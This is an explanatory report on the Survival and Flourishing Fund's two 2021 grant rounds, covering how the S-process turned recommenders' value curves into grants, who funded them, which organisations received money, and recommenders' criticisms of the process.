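# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 grant rounds

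## How the fund worked and how the 2021 process turned estimates into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic organisation that collects grant applications, arranges for independent people to evaluate them, and passes the results to a small number of wealthy donors, who decide where to give. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because of this arrangement. Its stated goal is to improve humanity's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing, and much of the money goes to research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. SFF ran two rounds in 2021, called 2021-H1 and 2021-H2. The two rounds led to recommendations for about $19.4 million in grants, up from about $5.4 million in 2020.

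SFF started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to human survival. The money had come from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had co-founded the Initiative, set SFF up with Tallinn's backing and helped design the S-process, its method of allocating money. SFF was therefore largely a way for Tallinn to give money on other people's judgement from the beginning. It has since grown, and expects its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

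Many people associated with SFF have taken part in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good with money and time. SFF has no formal tie to the movement.

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was one of the first engineers at Skype, supplied nearly all the money in 2021. Jed McCaleb, an American programmer who co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar, gave a much smaller share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) names only Tallinn and gives an estimate of $9–10 million to be granted that June. *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) names both men and gives an estimate of $8–12 million for the second round. McCaleb had also been listed among the funders a year earlier, in *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*.

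The Casey and Family Foundation joined them in 2021-H2. It is probably the Boston trust whose tax data appear in ProPublica's *Casey & Family Foundation*. That trust is a private foundation with four trustees, two of them named Marble, and it had about $39.5 million in assets at the end of 2021. The main evidence for the match is the similar name. The grantmaker directory Granted adds some support, because it lists 2022 gifts from the trust to the Center for Effective Altruism and to Cambridge in America, and charities of those names received money for SFF grantees in 2021.

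### From application to grant

Organisations applied through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021). They stated a "base amount" that they were fairly confident of using over at least a year, and they could add an "ambitious" request based on less certain plans. They described what they would do with half the money, how much they had in the bank, and which other funders had turned them down. They also set a minimum grant and, if they wished, a maximum. In SFF's examples, if the process allocated $5,000 to an applicant with a $10,000 minimum, the applicant would get nothing and the $5,000 would go to others. If it allocated $1.2 million to one with a $1 million maximum, the extra $200,000 would go to others.

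Every applicant needed charity status or a host that had it, so SFF's grant tables show a "receiving charity" beside each organisation. SFF welcomed late applications in both rounds, but the evaluators were free to ignore them.

Six evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, worked on each round. Tallinn drew up a list of candidates, with some input from the other funders, and chose the final six using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted varied outlooks and a mix of new and returning people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names the four who agreed to be identified: Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names three: the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, Habryka again, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The others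 stayed anonymous. Recommenders could publish their own numbers as long as they did not expose a colleague who wanted anonymity.

Some recommenders worked in the same small field as the applicants. Grace led AI Impacts, a research group, and Habryka led the team behind the discussion site LessWrong, and both organisations received grants in 2021-H1. The process handled conflicts of interest through recusal. In 2021-H2 the recommenders reviewed the applicant list, declared their conflicts, and voted on those declarations at their first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to it. The other five could still fund the applicant. Since a grant needed only one willing recommender, a recusal hurt an applicant less than it would have if the six had needed to reach a majority.

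The recommenders then turned their opinions into numbers. For each applicant, a recommender specified a marginal value function, a curve stating how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant had already received. Three settings fixed the curve:

- the value of the first dollar;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the total at which further money would do no good at all;
- the curvature of the line between those two points.

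The list also included a virtual applicant called "hold", which represented keeping the money for later rounds, so applicants competed with the option of waiting as well as with each other. The numbers had no unit, and the software compared applicants only within each recommender's table. A recommender who doubled every value in their table, including the values for hold, would therefore have changed nothing.

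In 2021-H2 the group met four times, for hours at a time, and one of those meetings was optional. At the first meeting they settled the conflicts, the schedule and who would look into which organisation. Between meetings the recommenders read applications, called some of the applicants and revised their curves. At the later meetings they voted on which applicants to discuss, using software that identified the largest disagreements, and at the end of the last one they locked their numbers. Late in the process they worked mostly on applicants whose grants might still change. They took less care over the curves of applicants with no real chance, so a recommender's full table is a poor guide to their view of the weaker applications.

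The funders specified similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they valued the next dollar each recommender would direct. These curves could also fall as a recommender's total rose, which let Tallinn trust one person's judgement more than another's without letting that person direct all the money. In 2021-H2, the most influential recommender directed roughly twice as much as the least influential, or about three times as much counting the money that recommenders sent to hold.

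Once both sets of curves were in place, the software allocated the money in steps of $1,000. At each step, it assigned a funder's $1,000 to the recommender that the funder's curve ranked highest at that point, and then to the applicant at the top of that recommender's table. It lowered the values to reflect the payment before allocating the next $1,000. The 2021-H2 grants totaled about $9.6 million, or roughly 9,600 steps. The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation" because everyone could use the curves already in the system to rerun the allocation under different assumptions about who controlled how much money.

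In both 2021 rounds, the funders could make final adjustments to the amounts the software calculated and could also make grants that the process had not recommended. Neither of SFF's two announcements gives the size of the adjustments. The published figures are therefore what the funders intended to give after seeing the result of the calculation, and readers cannot work out a recommender's curves from them. SFF also warned that some grants might fall through if the paperwork proved too difficult.

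### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a recommender, Ruth, gives an applicant's first dollar a value of 10 and lets the value fall in a straight line to zero at L dollars. Once the applicant has x dollars, the next one is worth

10 × (1 − x/L).

Ruth gives "hold" a constant value of 5 and has plenty of money to direct. The software keeps paying the applicant as long as she values its next dollar above 5, and stops at x = L/2, where the two values are equal. If Ruth sets L at $200,000, the applicant receives $100,000, after a hundred turns. If she sets L at $400,000, it receives $200,000. She values the first dollar the same in both cases, but the grant is proportional to L, her estimate of how much the organisation could absorb.

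For a straight line, the grant equals L × (1 − h/a), where a is the value of the first dollar and h is the value of hold. A more enthusiastic recommender sets a higher a, but further increases in a add less and less to the grant. With L at $200,000, doubling the first dollar's value from 10 to 20 raises the grant from $100,000 to $150,000, and the grant can never exceed $200,000. Doubling L always doubles the grant. Suppose a recommender is only mildly in favour of an organisation, with a first-dollar value of 6, but thinks it could use up to $1.2 million. The organisation will get $200,000, twice as much as Ruth's better-liked but smaller applicant.

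Curvature reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If Ruth bends the line so that value stays high for longer and then drops, for example with 10 × (1 − (x/L)²), the applicant with an L of $200,000 receives about $141,000. But suppose she believes the applicant has excellent uses for exactly $200,000 and none for a dollar more. She can make the curve extreme, which still leaves the grant slightly under $200,000, or she can enter $400,000 as the last useful dollar, which she doesn't believe. This problem arises because recommenders have only three settings, and SFF planned to let them draw any curve that never rises.

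The recommender, not the applicant, set L, so a large request did not automatically lead to a large grant. But a recommender with many organisations to assess and limited hours was likely to start from the amounts on the application form, so an applicant who could make a believable case for a large budget had good reason to ask for one. A low maximum could reduce a grant but never increase it. Setting a high minimum was risky because the applicant could lose the whole grant. In Ruth's example with an L of $200,000, a minimum of $120,000 would turn a grant of $100,000 into nothing.

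If another recommender, Tom, also values hold at 5 but thinks the applicant worthless, he enters zero. The applicant still gets its $100,000, because Ruth's share of the money is enough to pay for it and Tom's table doesn't affect how she spends it. If the software had averaged the two curves, the combined value would have been 5 × (1 − x/L). That line starts level with hold and drops below it as soon as the applicant receives anything, so the grant would have been zero.

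The software also treated Tom's zero the same way whether he thought the applicant was a waste of money or dangerous. His remedy was to talk Ruth out of supporting the applicant. The 2021-H2 rules allowed an ultimatum in extreme cases, but the bar was very high and nobody issued one.

If Tom enters exactly the same curve as Ruth, the total is again $100,000, because both stop at the same point. But Tom now pays part of it, which frees some of Ruth's money for the next applicant on her list. This gives each of them a reason to let the other pay for an applicant they both favour. The process relied on recommenders to act in good faith and not understate their numbers for that purpose.

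The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says that the design favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited to fund over those whom every recommender is excited to fund, and that the list does not represent the group's average opinion. "Excited" is a little strong, because when money is plentiful an applicant needs one recommender who prefers funding it to holding the money, and much of what it needs beyond that is a large enough L. Money may well have been plentiful in 2021-H2, when recommenders chose to hold part of it. SFF later gave the average opinion some weight by adding a "synthetic mean Recommender", an artificial participant whose curves average those of the real ones, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

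### What changed between rounds

SFF announced each round in nearly the same words, so the differences are easy to find. The comparison below covers the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019), the *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2020), both 2021 rounds, and the list for the first half of 2022 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

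| Round | Funders | Tool | Endorsement veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | Tallinn, SFF | Spreadsheet | Yes |
| 2020-H2 | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | Spreadsheet | Yes |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn, McCaleb | App | Yes |
| 2021-H2 | Tallinn, McCaleb, The Casey and Family Foundation | App | No |
| 2022-H1 | Tallinn | App | No |

The move from a spreadsheet to an app seems to have changed the working conditions more than the method. SFF otherwise describes the curves, the discussions and the funders' adjustments the same way for 2020-H2 and 2021-H1.

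SFF probably dropped off the list of funders because little remained of its original $2 million. Its own fund accounted for $920,000 of the recommendations in 2019-Q4 and $650,000 in 2020-H2, and it was also a funder in the round between them. From 2021 on, SFF organised the giving of other people's money.

Since 2019, any one recommender had been able to veto the group's official endorsement of a grant. The funders could still make the grant, but it would not appear on the published list. SFF promised to disclose every grant it made itself, vetoed or not, but by 2021-H1 that promise covered little because the money now came from Tallinn and McCaleb rather than SFF. The 2021-H1 table may therefore omit vetoed grants that the round prompted, and readers cannot tell whether it does.

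The 2021-H2 round began with the same rule, but the recommenders unanimously agreed to end it. Because any of the six could strike a grant from the public list, anyone who let a grant stand would have seemed to approve of it. One recommender would have felt obliged to veto a grant to one organisation, and would have done the same for two others that came close to getting money. Using the veto, however, would have hidden real grants from the public. Without it, the list could be fuller and no longer implied that every recommender approved of every grant on it.

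Recommenders still had no way to object to a grant on the list itself until 2022-H1, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund printed an asterisk beside any grant that a recommender wanted to disown publicly. The only grant with an asterisk in that round was $100,000 to the Earth Law Center.

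## What the published grant tables show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published tables list grants worth $9,756,000 for 2021-H1 and $9,609,000 for 2021-H2, a total of $19,365,000. These figures are sums of the rows, because the announcements give no totals. The same addition gives $1,820,000 for 2020-H1 and $3,605,000 for 2020-H2, so recommended giving in 2021 was about 3.6 times the 2020 amount.

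Both 2021 results fell inside the ranges SFF announced before the recommenders started work. The first round came out near the top of its $9–10 million estimate, and the second a little below the middle of its $8–12 million. SFF has often missed by more. SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) gives an estimate of $2.5–3 million for a round that ended about $600,000 above it. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million against an estimate of $10–20 million. SFF already expected to distribute $9–10 million before anyone had evaluated an application for 2021-H1, so an unusually strong set of applicants can't have been the main reason for the jump in funding.

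SFF has also given rounded totals for each year, which Longterm Wiki preserves in a copy of SFF's home page from February 2026:

| Year | SFF's total |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5 million |
| 2021 | $20 million |
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |

The totals are rough. The 2021 rows add up to $19.4 million, not $20 million. The gap between the total and the rows is wider for 2022, when the rows in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined list of all rounds add up to about $18.2 million. On either count, giving fell after 2021 before it grew again. The 2026 main round alone, at $63.64 million, is more than three times the size of the two 2021 rounds combined.

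### Whose money it was

| Round | Tallinn | McCaleb | SFF's own fund | Casey and Family Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-H1 | $920,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 | – | $1,820,000 |
| 2020-H2 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 | – | $3,605,000 |
| 2021-H1 | $9,513,000 | $243,000 | – | – | $9,756,000 |
| 2021-H2 | $8,859,000 | $250,000 | – | $500,000 | $9,609,000 |

McCaleb joined in the first round of 2020, a year before the rounds grew, and gave about $250,000 to each round he joined. His share fell from about 14% of a round to under 3% because Tallinn's contribution grew. McCaleb does not appear in SFF's combined list after 2021-H2.

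The growth in giving between 2020 and 2021 came from Tallinn. Total giving rose by $13.9 million, while his part rose by $14.7 million, from $3.6 million to $18.4 million. His increase was larger than the total increase because SFF's own fund, which had supplied $1.3 million in 2020, supplied nothing in 2021, and the Casey and Family Foundation's $500,000 replaced only part of that. SFF's fund had also started with Tallinn's money. If its grants count as his, he accounted for about 91% of the 2020 total and 95% of the 2021 total, so SFF depended on him almost as heavily before the growth as after it.

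The repeated amounts suggest that McCaleb and SFF each set a fixed budget per round. The tables include no explanation for why McCaleb's came out $7,000 short in 2021-H1.

The tables show which funder paid for a grant, but that is weak evidence of which funder wanted it. In 2021-H1, McCaleb's money went to seven recipients in amounts between $14,000 and $82,000. In 2021-H2, all of McCaleb's money went to one project, all of the Casey and Family Foundation's money went to another, and Tallinn paid the rest of both grants. Software that allocates money in steps of $1,000 would be unlikely to produce such a neat split. More probably, someone decided which funder would pay for what after the amounts were known, perhaps to save two funders some paperwork.

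### Why Tallinn gave more

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), Tallinn committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) explains that the minimum for 2021 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That price was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million. Tallinn reported giving $22 million in "endpoint grants", which are meant to exclude money that the recipient passes on to others.

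*Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2021) reports that he gave $4.3 million in 2020, mostly through SFF, which was about twice his minimum. This implies a 2020 minimum of a little over $2 million, which rose roughly sevenfold in 2021. Even if Tallinn had given only the minimum in 2021, he would have given more than three times as much as in 2020.

The pledge accounts for a large part of the increase. Tallinn does not say that the price of ether caused the increase, though it is fair to infer that a rise in his cryptocurrency wealth drove the 2021 growth. He gave $7.6 million more than the minimum and does not explain why. He does connect the price to his future giving, mentioning a further large charitable project that he would probably report later if ether held its value, since "SFF's s-process alone can't handle such amount". The pledge didn't require him to use SFF,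 so it explains the size of his giving better than it explains why he gave through SFF. The minimum kept rising in later years. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported $51 million against a commitment of $42 million.

Tallinn's figure for 2021 doesn't match SFF's tables. He counts $1.9 million to four organisations that use the money to make their own grants, but SFF's tables show $2.8 million from him to just two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The most likely explanation is timing, since SFF planned to distribute the 2021-H2 money at the end of November, and a payment delayed by a few weeks would have counted towards 2022. The $3.6 million difference between his $22 million and the $18.4 million in the tables is therefore only a rough measure of what he gave outside SFF.

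### Fewer and larger grants

| Round | Recipients | Average per recipient | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-H1 | 14 | $130,000 | $110,000 |
| 2020-H2 | 21 | $172,000 | $74,000 |
| 2021-H1 | 28 | $348,000 | $199,000 |
| 2021-H2 | 17 | $565,000 | $500,000 |

These figures combine what different funders gave to the same recipient in a round. In 2021-H1, SFF had 2.7 times as much money to grant as in the previous round. The number of recipients rose by a third, and the average grant doubled. In the second round of 2021, the total hardly changed, but the number of recipients fell from 28 to 17, which alone raised the average by more than 60%.

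The median grant grew almost sevenfold between 2020-H2 and 2021-H2, faster than the average. In 2020 a typical recipient got a modest sum and one or two got a lot. In 2021-H2, twelve of the 17 recipients got at least $450,000, and the other five got $130,000 or less. The recommenders may have become choosier, or the applicants may have had bigger plans. A list of all applications with the amounts requested would help explain the change, but SFF published only the successful ones.

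### The largest recipients

| Recipient | 2021-H1 | 2021-H2 | Total | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $675,000 | $1,417,000 | $2,092,000 | Made smaller grants, many of them for AI safety |
| LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,055,000 | $880,000 | $1,935,000 | Ran a discussion site and related projects |
| Alpenglow | $1,013,000 | $885,000 | $1,898,000 | Advised the British government on extreme risks |
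| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | $1,218,000 | $1,218,000 | Studied how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $1,207,000 | – | $1,207,000 | Taught reasoning skills at workshops |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $175,000 | $979,000 | $1,154,000 | Studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe |
| David Krueger's research group | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000,000 | Did AI safety research at Cambridge |
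| Andrew Critch | $898,000 | – | $898,000 | Did AI safety research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) |

Lightcone Infrastructure is the team behind LessWrong, and Alpenglow was later renamed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. If LessWrong and Lightcone are counted as one recipient, 39 projects received money in 2021, and these eight received 59% of it. Critch set up SFF and had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, so the list shows how closely connected the people in this field were.

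The largest recipient, the Long-Term Future Fund, was a regranter that distributed its money in much smaller grants. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) describes the fund's grants from that spring, including $6,917 for a research assistant to two people at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That centre also received $145,000 directly from SFF in 2021-H1. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism community, together received 14% of SFF's money for the year. The two funds, rather than SFF's recommenders, chose the final recipients of that share.

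Below the top eight, the main AI safety recipients were:

- the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies AI policy, with at least $608,000;
- Ought, which built tools that use language models to help people reason, with $542,000;
- BERI-CHAI, through which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports CHAI's researchers, with $498,000;
- the AI Objectives Institute, which works on aligning AI and other powerful systems with human goals, with $485,000;
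- the Topos Institute, which develops mathematics for understanding complex systems, with $450,000.

The EA Infrastructure Fund ($699,000) and New Science ($698,000), which was trying to build new institutions for life-science research, each received more than any of these except possibly GovAI. Smaller sums went to causes far from AI. Expii, an online platform for learning mathematics and science, received $388,000, the Charter Cities Institute received $137,000, and the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death, received $103,000.

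The "receiving charity" column gives a different ranking because many projects received their money through a host. Charities with the Centre for Effective Altruism's name took in $5.3 million, or 27% of the total, but the Centre was not a recipient in either round. The money was for the two regranting funds, Alpenglow and GovAI. The Center for Applied Rationality took in $3.1 million, of which $1.9 million was for LessWrong and Lightcone. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative took in $1.6 million, and together the three hosts handled just over half the year's money. Reading the column as a list of beneficiaries would therefore greatly overstate what some of these charities had to spend on themselves.

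### How much went to AI safety

SFF didn't sort its grants by cause, and nearly every row gives the purpose as "general support", so any figure for AI safety depends on how one classifies the recipients.

Projects devoted to AI safety or AI governance account for $5.1 million, or about 27% of the 2021 total. This figure covers Krueger's group, Critch, GovAI, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work on AI governance, Ought, BERI-CHAI, the AI Objectives Institute, AI Impacts, AI Safety Support, AI Safety Camp, Modeling Cooperation and two projects hosted by Convergence Analysis, one on AI strategy and one on AI and international relations.

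Adding five organisations with a strong interest in AI safety but a wider remit brings the total to $12.0 million, or about 62%. The five are the Long-Term Future Fund, LessWrong and Lightcone, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Topos Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. Counting them in full overstates AI safety's share, because a workshop on reasoning, for example, may have helped an AI researcher but also helped other people. The 62% also leaves out Alpenglow, whose policy work included AI. Including it would raise the share to 72%.

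The lower figure is too low as a measure of what the money was for. It excludes the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety grants, for example, because that fund also paid for other things. A figure above half is plausible, but confirming it would require a breakdown of how each of the broader organisations spent its grant, which the tables don't include.

AI's share of the funding has probably grown since 2021. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of 89 recommended organisations to assign each to one or two causes, and put 86% of the 2025 money under AI. Its method differs from the one above, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 86% is well above even the highest count for 2021.

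### What the tables leave out

The totals could be higher or lower than the amount recipients received. Some payments may not have been made, the 2021-H1 table may omit vetoed grants, and SFF warned in both rounds that it might add other grants later.

The tables also don't show how much of each grant each recommender directed, so readers can't tell from the size of a grant how many recommenders supported it.

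The tables omit rejected applicants, which is a bigger obstacle to judging the decisions. Without their names, outsiders can't calculate how hard it was to get money, check whether certain kinds of work did badly, or compare the organisations SFF funded with those it rejected.

SFF's published tables differ on who received one $253,000 grant in 2021-H1. The 2021-H1 page describes the grant as support for Trager and Barnhart's work on AI governance "in collaboration with GovAI". SFF's combined list has the same sum, funder and receiving charity, but lists the recipient as GovAI itself, which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If the combined list is right, GovAI received $861,000 in 2021 instead of $608,000, and 2021-H1 had 27 recipients instead of 28. The AI safety share stays the same, since the grant counts as AI governance under either description.

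## What recommenders and applicants said about the decisions

The fullest inside account of a 2021 round comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the six recommenders in 2021-H2. In December 2021, soon after the round closed, he published a long essay about the process, the applicants and what he thought had gone wrong. The essay is a good source on the rules, the meetings, his own reasoning and the objections he heard, but a weaker one on what the other five recommenders thought in private. He didn't serve in 2021-H1. He also wrote the essay in a hurry and warned that he hadn't marked every opinion as an opinion.

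Mowshowitz isn't an effective altruist and has deep disagreements with the movement, though he said he was judging it against what it would need to be, not against the popular alternatives. He had only praise for the other recommenders, given the assumptions they started from. He said they took the work seriously, shared what they knew and, as far as he could see, didn't manipulate their numbers. He criticized the design of the process, the shortage of time and the assumptions most of the group shared.

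No other 2021 recommender seems to have published anything comparable. Ben Hoskin, who served in 2021-H1, briefly covered SFF in his December 2021 review of AI safety charities and estimated that 75% of its money for the year had gone to things he would have funded. The remaining quarter is a large share to disagree with, but roughly what one would expect when each recommender can fund their own favourites. Oliver Habryka, who served in both rounds, said in Chen and Habryka's podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he had built the S-process in collaboration with SFF and was generally very proud of the work, but also wanted a funding system that required less trust.

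### Was there too much money?

Mowshowitz thought the 2021-H2 round had more money than good places to put it. He wrote that any one recommender in control of the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. The group came close to spending it all only by combining six people's lists. He could check this in the software's simulations.

The claim is about how many applicants each recommender considered good, and recommenders didn't all choose the same ones. The Charter Cities Institute, which supports new cities with their own laws, received $137,000 in 2021-H1 and nothing in 2021-H2. Mowshowitz had hoped its cities would allow medical trials that rich countries forbid, but when he asked, the institute told him plainly that this wasn't its aim. Another recommender might still have considered it a good applicant.

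He looked for more applicants. He recruited Emergent Ventures India, which makes small grants to talented individuals, and it received $115,000. He also asked the economist Robin Hanson about projects on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but Hanson had nobody to run one. This suggests that projects with people ready to carry them out were scarce.

Hoskin, writing the same month, also found that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or were already well funded. GovAI told him it had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two or three years, and wasn't actively seeking donations. SFF recommended $591,000 for GovAI in the second round.

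The round had money to spare, but other applicants could have used more. Hoskin said AI Safety Support had about eight months of planned spending in reserve. The Long-Term Future Fund had asked SFF for $1–1.5 million in the spring, according to EA Funds, and received $675,000. Mowshowitz regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, which got $450,000. He blamed the standard value curve and the institute's reasonable request.

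Mowshowitz meant only that there was too much money for existing charities that fitted familiar causes. He pointed out that a donor willing to buy whole companies and run them for the public good could spend far more. He attributed the surplus mainly to cryptocurrency fortunes, which is consistent with the link between Tallinn's pledge and the price of ether.

By 2024, when he served again, the surplus was gone. Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) describes more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality, and many worthwhile charities that got nothing. Part of the improvement came from a new rule that applicants normally had to win at least $10,000 from a separate group of "speculation granters" before the recommenders considered them. He had also felt able to wait in 2021, but in 2024 he thought that advanced AI might arrive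 soon and that donors should spend much faster.

### How closely the recommenders looked

Mowshowitz wrote that a number of applicants got six- or seven-figure grants "with remarkably little backing those decisions up". Only two grants in his round reached seven figures, to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center on Long-Term Risk, so he must mostly have meant six-figure grants. Usually one recommender investigated an organisation, and not for many hours, while the other recommenders relied on impressions they already had. Some organisations got no investigation.

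His account of Ought, which received $542,000, is an example. Ought was building research tools on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and he first thought it would do net harm by speeding up shallow research more than original thinking. After hearing the other recommenders, he decided it was probably positive and stopped looking into it, since he wasn't going to fund it himself. He learned only after the round, from an acquaintance, that Ought was also testing a theory of AI safety in which people and machines split a large task into small ones that they can check. He noted that others had been confused too. The recommenders who funded the grant may have understood Ought much better, but much of the support he heard seemed to come from knowing the people involved.

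The recommenders could draw on work from earlier rounds. Six of the 17 recipients in 2021-H2, which received 55% of that round's money, had also received grants in 2021-H1. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Habryka had served in 2021-H1 and in the round before it. Mowshowitz saw a danger in this, because a favourable decision in one round could lead to another in the next without anyone checking the first.

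Another recommender, from a later round, made the same complaint about time. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls the basic idea of the S-process attractive but its implementation bad. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour scoring about 150–200 applications by how much they deserved investigation, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The essay labels this example as cherry-picked, and the scoring was a first sorting, not a final decision.

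Mowshowitz said he could not have doubled his own hours. He proposed paying researchers to look into every applicant before the recommenders began, dig deeper into likely large grants and check the recommenders' notes for mistakes. He worried that this would favour whatever the researchers found easy to assess. Cost is a weak objection, since 1% of the round would have been $96,000.

Time was still short in 2024. Mowshowitz had to assess well over 100 charities in about the same time as before. He read most applications once, and even those he took most seriously usually got little more than a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was of limited help.

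The value curves had improved, however. Recommenders could now give an organisation's first $100,000 a high priority and anything beyond it little or none. The three settings used in 2021 had made this difficult. Inflated requests therefore did less to raise a grant. Applicants still made them, partly because Mowshowitz had published advice in 2021 on what the process rewarded, starting with asking for a lot of money. He spent part of the 2024 round marking such requests down.

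### The dispute over ALLFED's numbers

The recommenders argued at length about ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Some doubted that it could grow, or thought academics should take over the field it had founded. The sharpest complaint was about honesty. ALLFED used an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war to calculate how much good it did, and it hadn't changed the number after a critic told it the calculation was wrong.

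Invented figures can illustrate the objection. If the yearly risk of war is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, the average is 10.5%, and applying that average every year for a decade gives a 67% chance of war. But each peaceful year makes the 1% figure more likely to be right. Calculating the ten-year risk separately for each figure and then averaging the results gives 49%. The simpler method therefore overstates both the danger and the value of preparing for it.

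ALLFED replied that its figure came from a study that broke accidental war between the United States and Russia into steps and used historical data on false alarms. That study had already allowed for steps that had never occurred, so reducing the figure further would count the same evidence twice. ALLFED added that the figure left out deliberate war and any war involving China. ALLFED said its conclusion would change only if several of its most important assumptions were all near their pessimistic ends.

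Mowshowitz thought the error was real but minor. He did his own calculation during the round and still found ALLFED a very good investment, and most of the group seemed to agree. ALLFED received $979,000, though he believed the dispute had substantially reduced the expected grant. After he published his essay, he spent several hours on the phone with David Denkenberger of ALLFED, and ALLFED then lowered its estimate. By March 2022 Mowshowitz was satisfied and had no concerns about ALLFED's good faith.

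The argument about the arithmetic ended well, but it took up much of the group's attention. Mowshowitz regretted that they had looked less closely at whether ALLFED's food technologies would work, which mattered more in deciding whether ALLFED deserved nearly a million dollars.

### Grants that another recommender thought harmful

Mowshowitz warned that the process could easily fund a project that the group as a whole considered very harmful, because each recommender could spend money without the others' agreement. He connected this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each act independently and the one who most overrates an action is the most likely to take it.

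His example was the AI Objectives Institute, which received $485,000. It was the only funded organisation he considered actively harmful, and the only one whose endorsement he would have vetoed if the recommenders had kept that power. He accepted that some of its research, on making AI do what people want, was worthwhile. But he believed the institute wanted to bring AI under "democratic control" to impose its own politics, and he objected to both the method and the politics.

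A co-founder of the institute replied that it was trying hard to avoid a political agenda and wanted advice from people of different views. The institute thought markets and AI systems were alike in that both can pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about, but it didn't conclude that anyone should dismantle capitalism. It also thought that governments that intervene in markets often cause unintended harm, and it wanted to reduce both kinds of failure. The co-founder conceded that its early publications had overemphasized market failures. Mowshowitz answered that if the institute had no political agenda, its publications were highly misleading, and that he had other disagreements with it. Another reader thought the grant a poor use of money but not obviously harmful.

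The case shows only that one recommender's strong objection couldn't stop a grant. Mowshowitz doesn't say that most of the six recommenders thought the institute was harmful, and some who shared his unease were more worried that a political project would damage AI safety's reputation. He also reports that several projects lost their funding after other recommenders called them harmful. The design made it possible to fund a project that most recommenders thought harmful, but there is no known example from 2021.

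There is also an argument for letting one person go ahead. A reader of the essay pointed out that humanity should want riskier bets if it is currently on course to lose, and that groups usually choose safer ones. If any objection could stop a grant, very few might get through. Replying to a question about open-source software in 2022, Tallinn said possible negative side effects could spoil the expected value of "pretty much all longtermist interventions", meaning projects that aim to improve the distant future.

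Mowshowitz wanted recommenders to be able to enter negative numbers that everyone could see, so that each recommender could decide how much weight to give a colleague's warning. He didn't think the software could just subtract one person's harm from another's benefit, because the two sets of numbers have no common scale and people would have a reason to exaggerate. He also suggested first funding the organisations that most recommenders would fund if they controlled the whole budget, then dividing up the rest of the money. Recommenders would then not have to spend their own shares on favourites they had in common, or wait for someone else to fund them.

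SFF later added a way to collect objections. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* describes a group of organisations that give opinions on proposed grants. Recommenders typically see how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but the panel can't block a grant.

### How much went to effective altruist organisations

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the money in his round went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding in the titles of their applications. Those titles included the host charity's name, and he counted Lightcone too. Whether he was right depends on what one counts:

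| What counts as effective altruist | 2021-H1 | 2021-H2 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund | 7% | 22% | 14% |
| Every recipient with the movement's name in its own or its host's | 18% | 50% | 34% |
| The same, plus LessWrong and Lightcone | 29% | 59% | 44% |

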